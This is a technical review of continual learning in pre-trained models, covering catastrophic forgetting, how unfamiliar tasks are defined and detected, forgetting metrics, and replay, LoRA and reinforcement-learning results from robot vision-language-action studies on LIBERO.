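# Continual learning beyond the pre-training distribution: whether pre-trained models can adapt safely to unfamiliar tasks

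## What continual learning is, and what counts as outside the pre-training data

Continual learning is the training of a machine-learning model on data that arrives in sequence, with little or no access to earlier data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes it as incremental learning from a non-stationary stream. A stream is an ordered sequence of data or tasks, and it is non-stationary if the distribution of the data changes over time. Learning is incremental if it adds new knowledge without overwriting the old. Neural networks are bad at this, though people are good at it, so companies that receive new data often retrain a network from scratch on everything they have, despite the cost.

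Most models today begin with pre-training, a long first run on broad data such as web text or millions of photographs. Fine-tuning is later training that adjusts the model for a narrower purpose. Continual learning with a pre-trained model means fine-tuning it on one task after another. Experiments often find very little forgetting, but most use tasks that resemble the pre-training data. It is much less clear how well this result holds for tasks unlike that data, and some researchers argue that deployed agents will mostly face such tasks.

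### Forgetting and the main ways to train

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and drastic loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. Training on a new task adjusts the network's parameters to reduce error on that task alone, so they drift away from the values that worked for earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed that even a little training on new material wiped out much of the old. Hinton and co-workers had guessed in 1986 that the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if it sees them mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the reason for the forgetting.

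A network with all its weights frozen keeps every old ability but acquires no new ones. The ability to keep learning is called plasticity, and work throughout the field has to balance it against retention. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2024) write in *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* that full fine-tuning of a pre-trained image model erases the general features that made it useful, while a frozen model cannot learn what is particular to the new task.

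Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a fixed set of examples and raises the probability that the model assigns to each of them. The examples come from people or another model, so they may be quite unlike anything the model would have produced. On-policy reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. The model produces an answer or a movement, a checker scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Wolfe explains in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that the penalty in supervised fine-tuning grows steeply when the model gives almost no probability to an example, so training moves the model towards that example however different it is from the model's own output. Reinforcement learning does not move the model towards answers it never produces in this way. This difference affects how much each method forgets.

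Replay stores some examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. In their robot experiments, Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026) usually stored 1,000 recorded steps per task, or 15 to 20 per cent of that task's data, and trained on old and new data in equal parts (*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*). Pre-training data is harder to replay. As Wolfe notes, a language model's pre-training data is vast and often not public, so outsiders cannot easily store a representative sample of it.

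LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ and trains only $B$ and $A$, two thin matrices whose product has low rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. But while the addition is in place, it changes the output for old tasks as well as new ones, so the model can still forget old tasks even though its original weights are fixed.

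### Three shifts under one name

Researchers call data "out-of-distribution" when it differs from some earlier data. The term is unclear unless they specify which earlier data they mean, and work on continual learning uses at least three different kinds. In this section, $P$ is the pre-training data, $D_k$ is the training data for the $k$-th task in the stream, and $D'_k$ is the data for that same task that the model meets later, in use.

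- An unfamiliar task is one where $D_k$ differs from $P$: the task is unlike the pre-training data.
- Changed conditions are a difference between $D'_k$ and $D_k$: the task is the same, but the light, the camera position or the wording of the instruction is new.
- A difference between successive tasks is a difference between $D_{k+1}$ and $D_k$.

Differences between successive tasks, changes in conditions, and distance from the pre-training data can each occur without the others. For example, a robot arm might be pre-trained on many recordings of arms lifting crockery and opening drawers, in many rooms and from many angles. If it then learns to put a bowl on a plate and later to open a drawer in the same unchanged kitchen, the two tasks differ considerably, but both are familiar from pre-training. If it learns only the bowl task, from demonstrations filmed by one camera, and someone then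 moves the camera, the images no longer match those demonstrations, even though there is no second task and the pre-training data included many such views. If it learns to thread a needle with red thread and then with blue, always with the same light and camera position, the tasks are almost identical and the conditions never change, but both tasks are far from the pre-training data.

The older vocabulary of machine learning does not separate these cases. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard pair of definitions. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input does not, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In a semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, for instance because a classifier trained only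 on cats and dogs is shown a fox. The raincoat is a fair example of changed conditions, but the fox is harder to categorize because both definitions compare one training set with one test set, and a pre-trained model has had at least two training sets. Foxes are new to the fine-tuned classifier, but the pre-training data may have included thousands of them.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "out-of-distribution" relative to a stage of training. An input is out-of-distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. For example, a coding instruction in an unusual format can be ordinary relative to the pre-training data but unlikely under the data used for later instruction training. A model that fails on such an input has the knowledge it needs but does not follow the instruction,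 so the remedy is different from the one for missing knowledge.

Experimenters can also control fairly well how tasks differ. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, for this purpose (*LIBERO*, 2023). In one group of ten tasks, the robot always puts a grocery item in a basket and only the item changes, from alphabet soup to ketchup to milk. In another group, the objects and their places stay fixed and only the goal changes. A later group of ten, LIBERO-10, mixes these kinds of changes, with tasks such as putting a book in a caddy, two moka pots on a stove or a mug in a microwave. LIBERO's design determines how the tasks differ from one another, but whether any of them is unfamiliar depends on the model being tested.

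### How to tell whether a task is unfamiliar

The most direct way to tell whether text is new to a model is to search the pre-training corpus, which gives a definite answer in a small enough experiment. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a language model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typing errors, so a misspelt word is new to the model, and an experimenter can set the size of the shift by choosing how many words to misspell. The paper also acknowledges that true out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models with massive pre-training.

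For larger corpora, researchers rely on estimates. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that read both images and text, estimates how much a set of unusual images overlaps with the training data of open models. It estimates with 95 per cent confidence that the overlap is no more than 5 per cent for at least nine in ten such models. This is useful evidence, but an overlap count can miss close resemblance, because a task can be absent from a corpus that contains many similar tasks.

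When outsiders can't inspect a model's pre-training corpus, researchers sometimes use dates to judge whether a dataset could have been in it. In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted datasets by whether they appeared before or after an older language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They call the date a reasonable proxy but acknowledge that it guarantees nothing about what the model saw. A new dataset may also contain familiar material, such as school algebra.

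In a more instructive experiment from the same work, Koh and colleagues kept one set of mathematics problems and varied only the answers. One version had the full reasoning of R1, a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, another had only R1's final solutions, and the third had Qwen's own correct solutions. They treated R1's full reasoning as the furthest from what Qwen would write and Qwen's own solutions as the nearest. The same problems can therefore be near to the model or far from it, depending on how the answers are written, so calling a subject familiar or unfamiliar is not enough, at least for supervised fine-tuning.

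Another sign is how well the model does before any adaptation. For a robot or a language model, this is measured by zero-shot success, which is performance on a task without any task-specific training. Zhou and colleagues describe an equivalent test for image classifiers. It freezes the pre-trained network, averages the feature vectors of the labelled images in each class, and assigns each new image to the class whose average vector points in the most similar direction. The test uses labels from the new task, so it is not strictly zero-shot, but it leaves the pre-trained weights unchanged. A high score means that the network already had the features needed for the task.

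A low score before adaptation is harder to interpret, because a model can also do poorly on familiar material. The coding instruction of Wang and colleagues would produce a low score on such material because the model has trouble with the format. Long multiplication would too, since language models without a calculator still get long products wrong even though the web is full of arithmetic. A low score shows that the model cannot yet do the task as posed, but further evidence is needed to show that the task is unlike the pre-training data.

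The remaining sign is the probability that the model itself gives to the data. For text the usual measure is perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

where $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the words or word-pieces of the text and $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each one in view of those before it. Text that the model predicts well has low perplexity. If a language model is a fair summary of its corpus, text unlike the corpus should have high perplexity. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, could check this, because the developers of the OLMo language models have published their corpus. Perplexity was highly correlated with how often the word sequences of a statement occur in the corpus, and the main findings stayed the same when they used those counts in its place.

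That is the best validation any of these signs has for a large model, but the same study also shows the limits of perplexity. Haller and colleagues raised perplexity by adding typing errors and by rearranging sentences into the inverted word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character, even though the facts stated were as familiar as before. Perplexity therefore tracks surface features such as spelling and word order, which are the right thing to measure only for some purposes.

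Likelihood can also err in the other direction by making unfamiliar data look familiar, which is worse for anyone who relies on it as a warning. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) recounts that earlier image models sometimes gave higher likelihood to images from outside their training data than to images from inside it. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports a similar failure in language models, which tend to assign higher likelihood to short sentences regardless of meaning. It proposes using the ratio between the likelihoods from the fine-tuned model and the original one. This often works better than raw likelihood, though raw likelihood did better on some spam messages. However, the ratio identifies text unlike the fine-tuning data and doesn't show whether that text is also unlike the pre-training data.

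No single sign is decisive, but the signs fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is strong evidence. A task is unfamiliar by any definition if it is missing from a known pre-training corpus, the model fails it in several formats, and the model assigns it low probability. Many published experiments offer only one of these signs.

### The stream, the cut and the learner

The difficulty with hidden corpora is part of a wider problem. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue that a result in continual learning depends jointly on the data stream, how it is divided into tasks, and the learner. Words such as "similarity" mean something different for each. For the stream, similarity is how close two stretches are as data. For tasks, it depends on where the boundaries fall, since a broad task overlaps more with its neighbours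 than a narrow one does. For the learner, it is closeness in the model's internal representation, so two tasks can be similar for one model and very different for another. The breadth, order and rate of change of the experience also have a different meaning for each, and researchers seldom specify which they intend.

Korte and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy experiment. One small network, the teacher, changes its weights gradually along a fixed path, and a second, the student, learns to copy its outputs at successive points. The researchers divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks and kept the total amount of training constant. With more tasks, the student ended up worse on the stretches most unlike the final task and better on those that resembled it, even if it had trained on them much earlier. Reversing the order reversed this pattern, and shuffling the tasks removed it. A longer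 path, on which the stretches differ more from one another, left the student with a higher error overall. The networks are tiny, so the experiment can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a large model, but it does establish that the way the path is divided partly determines how well the student does on each stretch.

A similar effect occurs with real data. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) split a single forecasting dataset into tasks at different points in time and changed nothing else. Forecasting error, forgetting and the effect of later learning on earlier tasks all changed substantially for every method they tried. Two studies that use the same data can therefore report different amounts of forgetting because they split it at different points.

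A pre-trained model has already learned from a stream of data that the experimenter did not choose. Korte and colleagues treat the undisclosed pre-training corpus as something the study inherits through the model's initial state. The researcher can describe the later tasks in full but can only make assumptions about the earlier data, and every figure for forgetting depends on those assumptions. Studies that start from the same released model share the same unknown corpus, so researchers can use them to compare how near or far two tasks are for that model, but not to measure how far either task is from the corpus.

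### Measuring what a model forgets

The usual measure of forgetting in robot learning is negative backward transfer, or NBT, which Liu and colleagues defined for LIBERO. Let $s_i(j)$ be the success rate on task $i$ after the model has trained on every task up to task $j$, and let $F_i$ be the average drop on task $i$. With $K$ tasks in all,

$$F_i = s_i(i) - \frac{s_i(i+1) + \dots + s_i(K)}{K-i}, \qquad \mathrm{NBT} = \frac{F_1 + \dots + F_K}{K}.$$

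For each task, one takes the score just after learning it and subtracts the average of all later scores on the same task. Then one averages over tasks. Nothing follows the last task, so the formula for it would divide by zero; Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, state the convention that its term is zero. Suppose that a model learns three tasks with these results:

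| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.9 | | |
| After training on task 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | |
| After training on task 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The score on Task 1 drops to 0.1 and then 0.3 below its first value, an average drop of 0.2. The score on Task 2 drops by 0.2, and Task 3 contributes 0. The NBT is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or 0.133. An NBT of zero means no net forgetting, and a negative NBT means later training improved scores on the earlier tasks.

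Other papers use the opposite sign. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) measures backward transfer, for which negative values mean forgetting. This measure compares only the latest scores with the first ones and leaves out the newest task. For the same table, it is the average of −0.3 and −0.2, or −0.25. A reader comparing this with the earlier figure might think they described two different models.

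The more serious weakness of NBT is that it measures only how much performance a model loses, so a model that learns nothing gets a perfect score. If a model learns none of the three tasks, every entry in the table is 0, and so is the NBT. A model that stays at 0.2 throughout also has an NBT of 0. A milder form of this problem occurs in real experiments. Huihan Liu and colleagues trained a robot policy called Pi0 on three groups of LIBERO tasks, once from its pre-trained state and once from random weights. The average NBT was −0.032 with pre-training and −0.039 without it, so the model trained from random weights looks slightly better on this measure, even though its success rate was 0.655, compared with 0.863 for the pre-trained model.

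The size of the first score also distorts NBT. A fall from 0.9 to 0 adds far more to NBT than a fall from 0.4 to 0, although both tasks are completely forgotten. Huihan Liu and colleagues therefore also report a normalised version, which divides each drop by the first score so that complete forgetting always counts as 1. This version leaves out any task with a first score of zero. That prevents total failure from being counted as perfect memory, but it also means the result doesn't show the failure, so either version needs to be read alongside the success rate. Both versions cover only the tasks in the stream. Separate tests, such as the 14 benchmarks of general ability that Koh and colleagues ran, are needed to find out whether a model has lost abilities it had before the stream began.

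### What it means to adapt safely

In much of the literature on continual learning, a model counts as adapting safely if it keeps its old skills. An NBT near zero, together with good success rates, is evidence that it has. This standard is modest because the tests normally repeat the training conditions. The kitchen robot can succeed at the bowl task every time with the camera in its original position, but drop the bowl when the camera is moved.

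A stricter standard therefore requires that old skills still work under changed conditions. Ruiz and colleagues found that Pi0 kept nearly all of its performance on earlier LIBERO tasks in the original scenes, but its success on the same tasks with altered light, camera position or wording mostly collapsed as training went on.

Safety behaviour is conduct that developers have trained a model to keep, such as refusing harmful requests or staying within a limit on force. A language model can improve on every task in the stream and keep its general knowledge, yet become more likely to help with something dangerous. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites the TRACE benchmark, on which training on a sequence of new tasks eroded both safety alignment and general ability. A measure of task success would miss the loss of safety alignment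 unless the tasks included requests the model should refuse.

All of these standards apply to the model after some stage of training is complete. Another possible standard is that the model break no safety limit while it is learning. A robot that learns by trial and error may press too hard on a glass, or on a hand, before it finds the right grip, and a software agent may delete a file that nobody can restore. The harm remains even if the finished policy is faultless. The risk is greatest with on-policy reinforcement learning outside a simulator, because the model trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations requires no attempts during training, though the model must eventually act, if only in a test. Comparing scores before and after training cannot reveal these breaches, so someone has to record what the model does in between.

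## Why pre-trained models forget little on familiar tasks

Pre-trained models often meet the least demanding standard of safe adaptation, which is to keep old skills under the original training conditions. Much of the early evidence for this came from image classification.

### Size and pre-training in image classifiers

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pre-trained classifiers of several sizes on ImageNet21k, a collection of about 14 million images in some 26,000 categories. They then fine-tuned each one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, five classes at a time and without replay. The first five classes were aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the second five were dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A vision transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 points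 of accuracy on the first five classes while it learned the second five, and one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than half a point. In earlier work with the same kind of split, ResNet18, a small network, lost close to 40 points without protection against forgetting and about 5 with replay.

Larger networks forgot less than smaller ones only if they were pre-trained. Networks that started from random weights forgot far more than pre-trained ones, even when the researchers stopped fine-tuning the pre-trained networks early so that both kinds had the same accuracy on the first task. More pre-training data helped, but a sixteenth of ImageNet21k was enough to keep forgetting to about 3 points. Among language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, larger ones also forgot less when the researchers trained them on film reviews and then on Wikipedia.

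To find out why pre-trained models forget less, Ramasesh and colleagues measured how much the feature vectors of two classes overlap, where zero means the vectors are at right angles. In a ResNet101 without pre-training, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907. With pre-training it was 0.466, and it fell further in larger pre-trained models. If two tasks use different directions in feature space, adjusting the network for one should disturb the other less. This is a correlation across a few networks, so it is only a partial explanation. In most of these experiments, each task also had its own output layer, which later training could not overwrite, but a version with one shared layer gave similar results.

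### Imitation learning in robots

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers start with a model pre-trained on images and text, and usually train it further on a large set of robot recordings. Huihan Liu and colleagues compared two such models, Pi0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, with three small policies that had no robot or image pre-training. The large models have about 3 billion parameters and the small ones 15 to 26 million. In each of four groups of LIBERO tasks, every policy learned ten tasks one after another by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

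With 20 per cent replay, the average NBT was −0.016 for Pi0 and 0.027 for GR00T, compared with 0.245 for BC-Transformer, one of the small policies. The large models also learned more, with average success of 0.768 for Pi0 and 0.919 for GR00T, compared with 0.585 for BC-Transformer. Ruiz and colleagues later repeated the Pi0 experiment and found an NBT between −0.036 and 0.026 in each of the four groups, but the same policy mostly failed when they changed the conditions.

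Forgetting rises quickly as replay decreases. The table gives NBT for three amounts of replay, averaged over the three easier groups of tasks and separately for LIBERO-10, whose tasks differ most from one another.

| | Easier groups, 20% | 2% | 0.2% | LIBERO-10, 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.001 | 0.117 | 0.583 | −0.068 | 0.229 | 0.529 |
| GR00T | 0.016 | 0.184 | 0.747 | 0.059 | 0.525 | 0.766 |
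| BC-Transformer | 0.262 | 0.463 | 0.710 | 0.192 | 0.382 | 0.339 |

With 2 per cent replay, or 100 recorded steps per task, the large models forgot much less than BC-Transformer on the easier groups. On LIBERO-10, GR00T seems to do worse than BC-Transformer because it started with a higher success rate. It lost about three-fifths of its initial 0.854, while BC-Transformer lost nearly all of its 0.403. Huihan Liu and colleagues write that pre-trained models often reach zero forgetting even with this little replay, but in their results only Pi0 on the grocery tasks came close, with an NBT of 0.043.

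Without replay, both large models forgot heavily. On the grocery tasks, Pi0's NBT was 0.696 and GR00T's was 0.752, although both had learned the tasks with success rates above 0.9. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, hardly helped. GR00T forgot heavily even though the researchers had frozen its vision and language parts and trained only the part that produces movements. Freezing most of a model therefore does not protect its skills if the rest can still change freely.

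At 20 per cent replay, Pi0's NBT was near zero even when it started from random weights, so pre-training may not be the reason forgetting was so low. This version succeeded less often than the pre-trained one and so had less to forget, but that can explain only part of the result, because BC-Transformer succeeded about as often and had an NBT of 0.191. Model size seems to matter. When Huihan Liu and colleagues trained smaller versions of Pi0 from random weights, NBT rose from −0.052 in the largest to 0.110 in the smallest.

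With generous replay, a large network can forget little even without pre-training, and pre-training most clearly helps the policy learn the tasks better. Pre-training made more difference to forgetting when the researchers stored fewer examples. Without pre-training, Ramasesh and colleagues' larger classifiers forgot no less than their smaller ones, but none of them used replay, which may explain why the results differ.

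A model that performs badly on an earlier task may still retain part of the skill. Huihan Liu and colleagues took the vision-language part of Pi0 after training on a new task and retrained it on the previous one, using that task's full set of demonstrations. Pi0 regained its earlier peak performance in 6 to 11 per cent of the training steps it had first needed. BC-Transformer needed 33 per cent in one group of tasks and 136 to 187 per cent in the others. The researchers conclude that Pi0 retains much of the relevant knowledge. However, the additional training on another robot task might itself speed up relearning, so a model trained on the later task but never on the earlier one would be a better comparison. Recovery also requires keeping the old demonstrations, which could have been used for replay instead.

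Replay also works on physical robots. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Pi0.5, a successor to Pi0, on five tasks for one arm, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, and separately on five tasks for two arms. They scored each task from 0 to 100, with credit for partial completion, and measured backward transfer, which is negative when a model forgets. Backward transfer was −81.0 for one arm and −68.6 for two without replay, and +1.5 and +1.9 with 20 per cent replay.

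Zhu and colleagues also varied the buffer in the one-arm experiment. Backward transfer was +0.25 with a 2 per cent buffer and −8.95 with 0.2 per cent, a far milder loss than those on LIBERO. The percentages are not equivalent, though, because Zhu and colleagues always kept at least one whole demonstration per task, while the smallest LIBERO buffer held ten single steps. Backward transfer also depended on how often training used the stored examples. It fell to −21.1 when only 5 per cent of training batches came from the buffer and rose to +8.68 when half of them did, but the policy then learned new tasks less well. Most of the benefit therefore depends on settings that someone has to tune. When the researchers alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, the settings that had worked before led to severe forgetting of two-arm skills, and they had to replay examples of those skills more often.

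Old data also mattered in other robot experiments. In *RECALL* (2026), a policy trained only on newly collected data reached 28.4 per cent overall success, compared with 72.4 per cent when training mixed in the old data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expert Replay*, found that with a small buffer, an earlier instruction can trigger a goal that the robot learned later. For example, a robot told to put the bowl on the plate might turn on the stove. In selected runs from *PHASER* (2026), OpenVLA-7B, an open vision-language-action model, used ordinary replay on the LIBERO-10 tasks and succeeded in only 20 of 55 combinations of task and training stage. These runs are weak evidence about the average because they were selected and come from a paper that promotes a rival method, but they suggest that simple replay is not always enough.

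### Reinforcement learning without replay

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on five simulated tasks in sequence, with LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning. They used no replay or other protection against forgetting. They gave each attempt a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure and compared it with the average for a group of attempts. Most tasks took 10,240 attempts.

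Forgetting was close to zero in all three groups of LIBERO tasks. Success rose from 56.9 to 81.2 per cent on the bowl-placing tasks, with an NBT of 0.3 percentage points, from 55.6 to 93.2 per cent on the grocery tasks, with an NBT of 1.0, and from 83.0 to 89.8 per cent on tasks from LIBERO-10, with an NBT of −2.4. Hu and colleagues compared each task's first score only with its final one, whereas Huihan Liu and colleagues averaged over all later stages, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

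The model also kept its abilities on tasks outside the stream, with zero-shot success rising by 3.3 to 5.8 points on held-out tasks from the same groups. Methods designed to prevent forgetting helped little and often hindered learning. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, reached only 66.1 per cent on the bowl tasks. Training on all five tasks at once did better, at 85.8 per cent, but giving the weakest task more attempts closed most such gaps.

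In further experiments, Hu and colleagues changed the order of the tasks, gave each task its own camera position, lighting or robot position, lengthened the stream to 30 tasks, and tried two other models on two other sets of simulated tasks. Where they reported NBT, it never exceeded 1.6 points, and zero-shot success fell in only one case, by 0.6 points. Each task in the camera experiment kept the same camera position throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a learned skill still works after the camera moves.

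### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. Hu and colleagues ran three on the bowl tasks, with these results in percentages or percentage points:

| | Final success | Change from start | NBT | Held-out success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.2 | +24.3 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | −27.0 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
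| Small policy instead of the large model | 13.1 | −53.7 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 7.3 | −49.6 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

Each change made the results much worse, so the researchers conclude that the large pre-trained model, LoRA and on-policy reinforcement learning are all necessary. For the small policy, the drop in final success from 66.8 to 13.1 per cent reflects the damage better than its NBT of 11.4. The policy lost most of its ability on later tasks before it was trained on them, so it had little left to forget as measured by NBT.

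The ablations also isolate causes less cleanly than they appear to in the table. The small policy has 12 million parameters, a different architecture and no pre-training beyond 30 demonstrations, so we cannot use its failure to separate the effect of size from that of pre-training. In the full fine-tuning run, the researchers kept every other setting the same, including the learning rate. A rate that suits LoRA may be too high when every weight is trained, and a lower one might have reduced the forgetting.

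### Fisher energy

To explain why a large model should forget less, Hu and colleagues estimated how strongly training on a new task interferes with what the model has already learned. If training changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, the loss on the old tasks rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's behaviour on the old tasks is to changes in its weights. The full matrix is far too large to compute for billions of weights. The researchers kept only its diagonal, which has one sensitivity $f_d$ for each weight, and divided all the sensitivities by the largest so that they lie between 0 and 1. If $g_d$ is the gradient of the new task's loss for weight $d$, the Fisher energy is

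$$E_F(g) = \frac{\sum_d f_d\, g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}.$$

A new task's Fisher energy is an average of the weights' sensitivities, in which the weights that the task pushes hardest count most. Suppose a model has two weights, with sensitivities 1 and 0.01. A task that pushes only the second has a Fisher energy of 0.01, so it should do little harm. A task that pushes both equally has a Fisher energy of 0.505.

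The average was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small policy. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so in a very large model most changes for a new task should have little effect along the directions that matter for old tasks.

The measurement fits the forgetting results, but this explanation is incomplete. If gradients pointed in random directions, the small policy should be safe too, because with 12 million weights the typical cosine is already about 0.0003. Real gradients clearly don't point in random directions, and pre-training may shape them as much as model size does. Each model's sensitivities are also scaled by its own largest one, so a single extremely sensitive weight in the large model would lower its Fisher energy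 without making the other weights any safer. Fisher energy also doesn't account for how far training moves the weights in total.

### What LoRA contributes

The obvious explanation for LoRA's benefit is that a low-rank change can alter only a few directions in each layer. Hu and colleagues checked this by measuring each change's effective rank, roughly the number of directions it really uses, and its nuclear norm, which adds up its size over all directions.

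| | Average effective rank | Spread across layers | Nuclear norm | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

The rank-512 version used almost as many directions as full fine-tuning and still forgot almost nothing, so low rank cannot be the main protection against forgetting. The researchers emphasise that full fine-tuning changed some layers in many directions and others in few, and they suspect that the heavily changed layers lost what they had learned. A simpler possible explanation is the size of the change, which was about ten times larger in nuclear norm for full fine-tuning. The experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of uneven changes across layers.

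*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) provides further evidence that low rank is not what protects the model. Sawada and Goyal found that LoRA, especially at high rank, often uses far fewer directions than it could. Adding a term to the training objective to encourage the use of more directions lowered perplexity on Wiki text at every rank from 16 upwards. They also report substantial forgetting with ordinary LoRA in continual learning.

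When LoRA reduces forgetting under supervised training, the model often learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a sequence of language tasks. Average forgetting was 0.6 per cent with LoRA and 19.9 per cent with full fine-tuning, but final accuracy was 59.5 per cent with LoRA and 64.5 per cent without it. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier findings that LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning but also less improvement on the new task.

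Hu and colleagues saw little of this drawback and offer a reason. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and there were only about 50,000 attempts. The rank-32 addition has about 100 million trainable parameters, more than enough to store that information. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model far more to fit because each demonstration specifies every movement, so a small addition may lack the capacity.

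### Why the two robot studies disagree about replay

Huihan Liu and colleagues found replay essential, and Hu and colleagues found it unnecessary. Their different training methods explain most of this conflict. In both studies, supervised fine-tuning without replay caused severe forgetting, even with LoRA. Liu and colleagues saw this in Pi0, where they used LoRA for the language and action parts. Hu and colleagues saw it in OpenVLA-OFT when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and kept LoRA, with an NBT of 78.7 points. Reinforcement learning does not need replay, at least on these tasks, probably because training on the model's own attempts changes its earlier behaviour less. When Hu and colleagues added replay of expert demonstrations to reinforcement learning, final success did not improve.

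The starting points also differed. Pi0 began each group of tasks from its general pre-training and had to learn the simulated robot's tasks from demonstrations. The models of Hu and colleagues had already had some training on the same kind of task, so reinforcement learning had less to change. Their task sequences were also usually half as long. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the low forgetting comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the earlier training on similar tasks.

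### How familiar the tasks were

Before the stream of tasks began, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on demonstrations from the same set of tasks, using 10 for the bowl and grocery groups and 432 for LIBERO-10. The models then succeeded in roughly 56 to 83 per cent of attempts on the LIBERO tasks. The researchers left out tasks with a success rate near zero because they wanted reinforcement learning to refine skills the model already had. Most of these tasks were therefore familiar, judging by the models' performance before adaptation.

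This also limits what a low NBT can show. On LIBERO-10, training on the whole stream raised success by only 6.8 points, so a model that lost all of that gain would still have an NBT of just a few points. The grocery tasks are a stronger test, because the model gained almost 38 points and kept them. The hardest case was RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks such as turning on a tap, where a version of Pi0 improved from 18.9 to 29.5 per cent success with an NBT of −0.1. But that model had already trained on 240 demonstrations, and low success alone does not make a task unfamiliar.

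Zhu and colleagues object that high scores in the imitation results may reflect skills the model had already learned, because developers often include standard benchmarks in the pre-training data of robot models. They also object that both earlier studies scaled the robot's movements using statistics from the whole stream of tasks, which reveals something about future tasks. On their physical robots, scaling each task separately disrupted learning, but keeping the first task's scale throughout worked well.

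The objection about overlap is weaker against the 20 per cent replay result than it first seems. Huihan Liu and colleagues also trained a Pi0 that started from image and text pre-training alone, with no robot recordings. It averaged 0.899 success and 0.016 NBT on the three easier groups, which robot tasks in the pre-training data cannot explain. This is a hopeful sign for unfamiliar tasks, since the model had never learned to control a robot, but it applies only where someone has stored a fifth of the old data. The tasks within each group were also similar, and the model had probably seen many bowls and drawers in ordinary images.

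Neither robot study varied how familiar the tasks were while keeping the rest of the training fixed. The studies therefore cannot show whether a model would still forget little when learning tasks for which it has few useful skills, or whether it could learn such tasks at all. Near-zero forgetting might depend on familiarity, because a model that can almost do a task needs only small changes to learn it.

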